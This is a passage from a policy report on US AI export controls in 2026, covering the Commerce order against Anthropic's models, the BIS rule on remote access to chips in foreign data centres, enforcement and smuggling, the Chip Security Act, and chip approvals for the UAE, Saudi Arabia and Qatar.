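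The court never reached these questions because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. That left the department free to try the same theory again. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had given that possibility as his reason for suing and asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

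### Competing accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that the episode began with Amazon's report, but they disagree about how serious the finding was and how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) carried his account. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays a senior official's remark to Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging. These accounts are consistent, but both come from the administration.

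Anthropic's account is different. One unnamed source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. The company later said that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could match the results in Amazon's report, and that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is the only source for both of these later statements.

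Some reports pointed to China instead. According to one, which Hoefer marked as single-sourced, a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with it. Better evidence supports a related claim, that officials distrusted some of the organisations Anthropic had given early access. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, relayed a Washington Post report that the administration had considered export controls for this reason after reviewing a list of 111 organisations.

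Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which summarises Wired's report, Anthropic revoked the carrier's access immediately when the White House asked it to, before anyone had threatened export controls. The episode may help explain why officials were impatient with Anthropic on 12 June, but not why they acted that day.

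Political hostility is another possible motive. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other companies' comparable models. This is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it, and two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict a model.

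### Screening users by nationality

Under the EAR, a foreign person is, with a few exceptions, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. An online service typically has a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which establishes citizenship. Location makes a Canadian working in San Jose look like a domestic user and an American visiting Paris look like a foreign one.

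Business accounts are even harder to screen. The customer may be an American company with foreign staff, and the AI firm may not know which employee is typing. Some customers build the model into their own products, whose users have no direct relationship with the AI firm. Automated agents also send queries when nobody is at the keyboard. Because civil penalties under the EAR do not depend on intent, Anthropic could have been liable for every foreign user it failed to catch. With the order already in force, a complete shutdown was the only safe way to comply.

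A workable screening system would need several things that Anthropic lacked on 12 June:

- proof of citizenship or residency from individual users, with secure storage for the documents
- contracts that oblige business customers and cloud resellers to check their own users
- a rule that attributes an automated agent's queries to the person or company running it
- access records that an auditor can inspect
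- enough time to introduce all this before penalties apply

Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to a separate law-firm article on Mondaq. This is a first step, but a firm with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect an enormous number of identity documents, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

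In his second letter, Lutnick approved organisations by name and included their foreign employees. This was simpler because Anthropic only had to recognise a customer's account, not check anyone's passport. The method works for a restricted model with a hundred or so users, but not for a consumer product like Fable 5. For that kind of product, an order limited to the countries in section 744.22 would have been much easier to follow, because firms can block connections by location. Some users would have evaded the block, but Anthropic could have kept serving most of its customers.

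### What Anthropic agreed to, and the limited release of GPT-5.6

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for promises from Anthropic. In his letter, quoted by 9to5Mac, he wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", to work with the government on protocols for future releases and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is longer and includes giving government evaluators early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. The company also promised to notify officials quickly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless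 coding requests more often.

Several of these promises work like disclosure duties, except that only the government receives the information. A licensing power gave the government information that no disclosure statute required. The promises are less secure than statutory duties because Anthropic calls them commitments and has not set out any penalty for breaking them. The government's main leverage is that it could send another letter.

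The same threat affects the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, which President Trump ordered on 2 June. Ten days later, Commerce showed that it could take a model off the market in an evening, and developers now have to consider that when deciding whether to cooperate.

OpenAI cooperated with a White House request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step towards wider availability, but objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration got a similar result from OpenAI by request, without relying on the disputed reading of export law.

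### The effect on allies

The June order applied equally to friendly and hostile governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to both models while evaluating them. While the models were offline, Macron made his remark at the G7 about turning off the switch. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

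Just Security also pointed to a memorandum, issued a week before the order, in which Trump told national-security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system on which American personnel depend. The government then made Anthropic disable AI systems on which allies depended. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling", since the same government was loosening its controls on advanced chips for China.

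Some critics objected more to the lack of a procedure than to the use of government power. Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argued that officials resort to emergency controls and private pressure because they have no standard way to evaluate a model's risks and choose a proportionate remedy.

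## How chip licences reach data centres abroad, and how breaches are found

Chips are easier to regulate than access to AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones, but a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, carries serial numbers and needs a building with a heavy power supply. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of those, and a small group of manufacturers builds the servers. US officials can therefore watch a few firms instead of millions of users. The EAR cover the chips made in Taiwan because the factory there depends on US technology.

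Chips also differ from weights in that nobody can copy them. A ministry that passes a hundred chips to another agency has a hundred fewer, and must buy any more from the same few sellers.

Control over chips is still far from complete. Chips are expensive for their size, which makes them worth smuggling, and customers can use them remotely from another country. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally import the best chips could rent them in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, according to Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*, which cites Al Jazeera.

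### The licence requirement for data centres

On 19 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted that rental business with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers already needed a licence to ship chips to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. They now also need one if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power over a network.

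The requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company involves none of these, so the new control apparently does not cover data centres on US soil. It does apply to American operators abroad, for whom WilmerHale found no exception. The firm noted that the duty falls on whoever holds the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

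BIS also considers whom a data centre's customers serve, which is the closest the rule comes to regulating models. According to Holland & Knight, a data centre can fall under the control when its customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. An American AI firm could therefore create a licence requirement by renting servers in Norway and using them to sell a Chinese company access to its model, if the service runs on enough computing power.

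The control is less explicit about governments. The summary refers to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, while the explanation refers to an "entity". A Chinese ministry is an entity headquartered in China, so the control probably covers it. A Saudi ministry can rent any amount without triggering this requirement, because Saudi Arabia is not in D:5.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. But direct sales to restricted countries and their companies still face a presumption of denial, apart from a limited route for weaker chips going to China or Macau, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get approval to rent a powerful chip than to buy one. That makes some sense, since the operator can cut off a tenant's access.

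The control does not apply to computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the exemption ends if the system generates any new content. Katten found that the rule contradicts itself, because its operative text exempts recommender systems but its introduction says their operators need a licence after 90 days.

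Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold also have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observed that BIS had not identified the prohibition that such a licence would lift. Most operators regularly replace and expand their hardware, so future restrictions could affect them, but they may have little effect on an operator that buys no more US chips.

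### How many chips make 12 million TPP

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The formula doubles this figure because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually count the two separately in their advertised speeds, so multiplying an advertised speed by the bit length is enough. If a chip works with numbers of several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

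An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre crosses the threshold with the 758th chip. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data. BIS does not count that gain, and using the higher figure by mistake would give 379 chips. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so its count is also 758.

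The same calculation for newer chips, based on Nvidia's published speeds, gives much smaller numbers.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 140,000 | 86 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72. On the figures above, a Chinese customer could rent one rack without a licence but not two. However, Nvidia advertises that a Rubin chip can perform 50,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers when running a finished model. If BIS accepts that figure, the chip's TPP rises to 200,000 and a single rack is over the limit.

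WilmerHale called the threshold notably low and pointed out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. It is also low compared with what frontier training requires. At theoretical peak speed, 758 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which BIS once controlled model weights. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of peak speed, so the same work would take more than five years.

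But BIS also wants to limit the running of models. It wrote that computing power on this scale could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A government does not need to train a frontier model for any of these, because it can download one and run it on a few hundred chips. The low threshold suits that concern better than BIS's first stated aim of keeping Chinese companies from training advanced models.

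Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between their own buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one system, even if they are only linked digitally. The law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether BIS would count the rentals of two unrelated Chinese customers together. Katten advises operators to keep a running total for each customer group.

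### The five countries and the chip factories

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends only on where the chips are going. It has no 12-million threshold and applies whatever the buyer's purpose. A supplier needs a licence even to send an Indonesian ministry one server for its own files. When deciding whether to grant a licence, BIS considers US security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with US enforcement. The UAE has separate terms.

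The monthly reports covering exempt recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are due by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the exact product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. Over time, BIS would build a register of the chips that American companies hold in these countries, which it does not get from ordinary sales to countries where no licence applies.

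The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. A ministry in Kuala Lumpur that needs computing power quickly therefore has a reason to rent from an American company. Renting leaves it dependent in the way Macron warned about at the G7.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Commerce also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the possible consequences include import restrictions and Entity List designations. Singapore's government said it was studying the measure and had spoken to US officials about trusted access for its companies. Malaysia's trade minister had meanwhile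 announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tightened the rules for factories that make and package chips. These rules are meant to stop a restricted company from designing its own AI chip and having a foreign factory produce it under a harmless-sounding description. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had set out checks for these factories. Under the current rules, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to show this when the chip's designer comes from a restricted or high-risk country.

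This has a side effect on Israel, a US partner. Holland & Knight noted that Israeli designers of advanced chips can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

### What suppliers have to find out

BIS cannot see who rents computing power in a data centre in Johor or Frankfurt, but the operator usually can. The operator also needs chips from suppliers that are subject to US law, and the November rule relies on that dependence to make companies collect information about who the renters are.

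Before shipping, the supplier must ask what checks the data centre makes on its own customers. The answers must cover whether anyone from a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly, so checking the customer's address or even its immediate parent company is not enough. Holland & Knight thought BIS had broadened the idea of an ultimate parent by including control as well as ownership. A Chinese investor with a minority stake may still control a company, for example through special voting rights, and a company register may not show this.

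The supplier must also keep records and tell the recipient that a later change of use may need a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the EAR's usual broad definition of knowledge applies.

If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can rebut the presumption by resolving the doubt before it ships. The control applies only to suppliers that know of a prohibited use, so without the presumption a supplier could avoid it by staying ignorant.

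Katten recommends that operators write these duties into their contracts, with a ban on resale to restricted customers and rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It gives similar advice to banks that lend to data centres. If lenders follow the advice, a data centre that has never dealt with BIS may have to identify its Chinese customers to get a loan.

This system gathers far more information than BIS could collect with its own staff, but most of it stays in company files. The supplier must be able to produce it on request, but BIS will ask only if something draws its attention. The information is also only as reliable as the data centre's answers. An operator may not know who is behind a reseller, or may give a plausible but false answer that the supplier has little means of checking.

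Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The new BIS control is stricter for large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's condition, but that is more than five times the BIS threshold.

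### Objections to the rule

BIS describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls". If a Chinese company needs a licence to receive a chip in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let the company use the same chip there remotely without one. This argument is persuasive as policy, but the earlier cloud opinions make it difficult to say whether ECRA gives BIS the power to act on it.

Industry lawyers object most strongly to BIS's claim, in the introduction to the rule, that an older control on shipments "for" a restricted company had never been limited to deliveries to that company. On this reading, the older control already applied when a restricted company bought the chips through someone else or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS urged companies that had broken the older control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster called the agency's assertions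 about earlier deployments significant but contestable.

The word "for" can have that meaning, since people often buy things for somebody else. But BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, and operators could reasonably have relied on that. A small data centre with one dominant Chinese tenant may be well below 12 million TPP, and so outside the new control, but may have been in breach of the old one for years. Its operator now has to decide whether to disclose this, and Katten suggests speaking to a lawyer first.

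The procedure was unusual too. BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this form for emergencies. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to publish it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

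The announcement reflected an open dispute within the administration. Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, may have held back to avoid a quarrel with China. China's foreign ministry called the new rule economic coercion and promised countermeasures.

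The split matters to companies because BIS will have to interpret and enforce a rule that other agencies wrote, and because the rule may change. Applicants under case-by-case review have little information so far about how the officials deciding their cases understand it.

### Penalties and recent cases

Under ECRA, a person who wilfully breaks the export rules can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and fined up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without going to court, up to about $375,000 per violation at 2025 rates or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If an H100 costs $30,000, an unlicensed shipment of 758 is worth about $23 million and could bring a civil penalty of up to about $45 million. For many companies the worse threat is a denial order, which bars them from trading in US-origin goods.

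A company that discovers its own violation can make a voluntary self-disclosure to BIS, which usually lowers the penalty. Since April 2023, BIS has also treated a deliberate decision to conceal a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty. Self-disclosure works best with large companies that have compliance departments and expect to be exporting for years. A shell company set up to move one batch of servers has no reason to report itself.

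The largest settlements have involved established companies in neighbouring parts of the industry:

- Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei, a record for a BIS civil case at the time.
- Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.
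- Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. That was about twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum.

Cases about AI chips themselves have mostly been criminal prosecutions of intermediaries. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors allege the scheme involved about $2.5 billion in sales to a company in Southeast Asia. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

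If prosecutors prove that allegation, one buyer accounted for more than fifteen times the amount in the Texas case. Enforcement results therefore depend heavily on whether investigators find a few very large schemes, and the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how much they have missed.

Other governments can also bring cases. Reuters reported that prosecutors in Singapore had charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected smuggling to China. The company says it complies with export-control law and will cooperate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

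All these cases concern physical goods, or software that a customer received. The data-centre control is too recent to have produced any cases, and a violation will be harder to prove. Investigators who find a server in Shenzhen know that somebody moved it there. If they find one in Malaysia, where it is supposed to be, they need customer records, ownership documents and usage logs to show that it did computing for a Chinese company above the threshold.

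### Inspectors and estimates of smuggling

BIS posts export control officers at US embassies and consulates, who visit foreign buyers to check that goods are at the locations listed in the paperwork. In mid-2025 it had about a dozen officers worldwide, only one of whom covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. That region includes four of the five countries BIS now considers high-risk. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* concluded that such limited resources had made a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible.

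Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It based the estimate on press investigations, traders' claims and assumptions about unreported smuggling. The following month the Financial Times put sales of restricted Nvidia chips in China at $1 billion or more over three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people involved in the trade.

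One figure counts chips over a year and the other counts money over a quarter, and both are now old. If the chips are H100s, even the low end of the think tank's range is enough for about 13 clusters at the November threshold, and the median is enough for about 185. The width of the range suggests that inspection is inadequate, because a government with an adequate system would know the number more accurately.

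According to Infobae, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the chip diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That may be true of the discovered cases, but it doesn't rebut an estimate that tries to include undiscovered ones. Tom's Hardware reported that some of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips had recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

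### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a way of verifying that exported AI chips have not been diverted, with some of the evidence coming from the chips themselves. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version.

The simplest way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server messages the chip, which returns a reply that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Slow equipment can make the chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer as long as its signing key is secure.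 Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

Such a signal can show that a chip is probably still in Malaysia, though not which building it is in. It may be less reliable near a border, and a chip does not reply if its owner keeps it offline, but inspectors could check the chips that do not reply first.

The Chip Security Act has become more flexible as it has moved through Congress. A 2025 text from the House Rules Committee would have required location verification before a chip left the country. It would also have required licence holders to disclose promptly to BIS any credible information that a chip had been diverted. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce up to a year and allows other methods, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic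 audits need not be random, so an operator who knew when the auditors were coming could move the evidence first. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and Commerce could meet it by requiring unannounced visits.

The industry's main objection was technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. There is other evidence that tracking is feasible. Reuters' sources said that Google already tracks the location of chips across its own data centres. Slashdot's *US Bill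 Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, citing NBC News, reports that six companies that track sensitive shipments wrote in support of the bill, though they might gain business from it.

Nvidia has also warned against back doors and "kill switches", remote controls that could disable a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill requires neither a kill switch nor geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. This answers the objection, but it means that if a signal showed that a chip had reached China, US officials would know where it was but could not turn it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter rule in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect.

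By 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the final package. The package was also to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese AI firms' remote access to chips abroad.

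In the same week, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits. Nvidia had introduced the software a year earlier as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips, and had declined to say whether it could help against smuggling.

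Location tracking would help with smuggled chips far more than with rented ones. A chip in Malaysia used by a company in Beijing gives the same location signal as one used by a Malaysian hospital. BIS still has to rely on the operator's customer records to tell them apart.

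## How Washington decided on AI chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Before 2025 the United States blocked large exports of AI chips to the Gulf because officials feared they would reach China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Washington has since approved up to 35,000 chips each for companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and 300,000 for Qatar. Suppliers no longer need a licence to send chips to the UAE government. Freedom House rates all three countries Not Free. Officials changed their judgement of US security and foreign policy, and ECRA leaves these decisions to that judgement.

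### How an application moves through the agencies

A supplier files an ordinary licence application with BIS, which refers it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy under a 1995 executive order. The departments have 30 days to recommend approval, refusal or conditions. If they disagree, an interagency committee chaired by the Commerce Department takes the case, and a department that loses can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. The process should end within 90 days. For chips bound for the Gulf, it could take months and often ran late, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times.

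The main Emirati recipient is G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, whose cloud division is Core42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. MGX is Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund. Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

### From the May 2025 framework to the first approvals

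The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperating on AI in May 2025. The proposal would have let the UAE buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). American companies with data centres in the country would have received most of the rest.

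The best-known project under the framework is Stargate UAE, a data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The partners planned a gigawatt of capacity and hoped to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

The framework did not authorise any shipments, so suppliers still had to apply for licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell-generation GB300s each for G42 and Humain. If each GB300 counts as a single processor, 35,000 would draw about 70 megawatts, or 7% of Stargate UAE's planned capacity. They would still provide about 100 times the computing power that a data centre can now rent to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a licence.

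### The July 2026 rule

Eight months later, BIS replaced individual approvals with a standing exemption for selected recipients in the UAE. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July and appeared in the Federal Register on 14 July.

BIS had been enforcing its chip-licence requirement for several country groups, including D:4, which lists countries of concern over missile technology. It did not enforce the requirement for countries also in A:5, the group of close partners. The rule moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, which by itself would have ended chip licensing for everyone in the country. BIS therefore wrote a separate licence requirement for the UAE and listed the recipients exempt from it.

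| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Sensitive goods under the STA exception |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Eligible |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Eligible |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Not eligible |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not eligible |
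| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list | Not eligible unless BIS adds them |

The Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception lets suppliers send certain military, satellite and industrial items to trusted recipients without individual licences if they meet its conditions and keep records. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the US rule widens the UAE's access to licence exceptions, correcting some press reports that these goods were licence-free for the whole country.

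For chips, the exemption applies only if the ultimate recipient and every end user are on the list. If G42 orders servers for a state-owned oil company to use, the supplier needs a licence. End-use controls still apply, so G42 would trigger the November 2026 control on data centres if it rented large numbers of its chips to a Chinese company.

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers US security and foreign policy and the company's compliance record. The Defense and Energy Departments have no stated role, although they review ordinary applications. Once a company is on the list, its suppliers don't need a review of each shipment.

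BIS expects to receive about 50 fewer licence applications a year as a result. Suppliers using the STA exception must still file shipping records, so the government will know what they sent, but it can no longer question those sales beforehand. BIS did not explain how it chose the eight American companies. Anthropic is not among them and would have to apply for a licence.

### What becoming a "U.S. company" would mean

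G42 and Core42 have 270 days of pre-approval. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will need to apply to keep their status. But under the regulation itself, their authorisation expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no test of whether they have become U.S. companies. Even a restructured G42 would therefore apparently depend on BIS to act.

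The phrase has puzzled export-control lawyers. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) set out several possibilities. G42 could incorporate in an American state, sell a majority stake to an American company, or put its most sensitive operations under a separate US-controlled board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about a majority sale. The Wall Street Journal's sources said Emirati officials had told Washington that they planned for mostly American ownership. But June Park, a political economist who spoke to EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the existing status instead of restructuring.

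These options would have very different effects. If registering in Delaware were enough, Sheikh Tahnoon could control the same chips in the same buildings through an American company. A majority sale would give American owners the final say, although the data centres would still be on Emirati territory. A sale would also damage G42's business, because the company sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data beyond the reach of US law, and American courts can order US companies to hand over data stored abroad.

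G42 has said only that it already has substantial US ties and will comply with the requirements. The vague wording is useful to Washington, and the deadline gives officials a chance to end the exemption if chips leak to China, or to ask for something in return for renewing it. EnterpriseAM also suggested that the administration might want a stake in G42, as it took one in Intel, though nobody has reported such a demand.

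### Why Saudi Arabia has less

Humain received as many chips as G42 in 2025, but Saudi Arabia has not received a similar exemption. BIS can revoke a Saudi licence for a particular product or user, and Park warned that access under such licences "may be ephemeral".

Defence ties are part of the explanation. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since September 2024, a status it shares only with India, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally. Supervision may also be a factor. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, and Park found it unclear whether Humain has a comparable arrangement. The two countries do not clearly differ in their links to China. G42 has divested from Huawei, but some Emirati state funds still invest in China. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

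### What the government published

The published July rule states who may receive chips, for how long and on what grounds, which is unusually open for a decision about named foreign companies. The security terms behind it are harder to find. EnterpriseAM quoted Hdeel Abdelhady, an export-control lawyer in Washington, as saying that outsiders do not know all the considerations in the US-UAE agreements or how they are linked.

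The Qatar deal of 23 November 2026 came with much less detail. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives totals through 2028 of up to 100,000 chips for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that US companies operate. Its one sentence on the conditions mentions physical security, remote access and customer checks, and describes them as similar to those in earlier deals in the region. It does not make clear whether the operators must refuse Chinese customers or only identify them.

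Ordinary licences usually stay secret, but ECRA lets a congressional committee publish licensing information if the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee used this power on 19 November to publish files on China. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved more than 800,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, including some on a Pentagon list of firms with military ties. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, which summarises New York Times reporting, reports that journalists visited the offices of two companies in the files and found them empty. Commerce had said that every allocation carried little risk of diversion. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200 chips to China.

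No comparable files on the Gulf are public. The China files show why such files would matter. When officials say they have checked a buyer, it is hard to assess that assurance without knowing what they checked.

### The case for the approvals

BIS justified the July rule mainly by citing the US alliance with the UAE. The UAE has worked with the United States against Iran for decades, and it fought alongside American forces in the war that began in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Emirati officials then lobbied the White House for better treatment, pointing out that India had gained trade benefits after becoming a defence partner.

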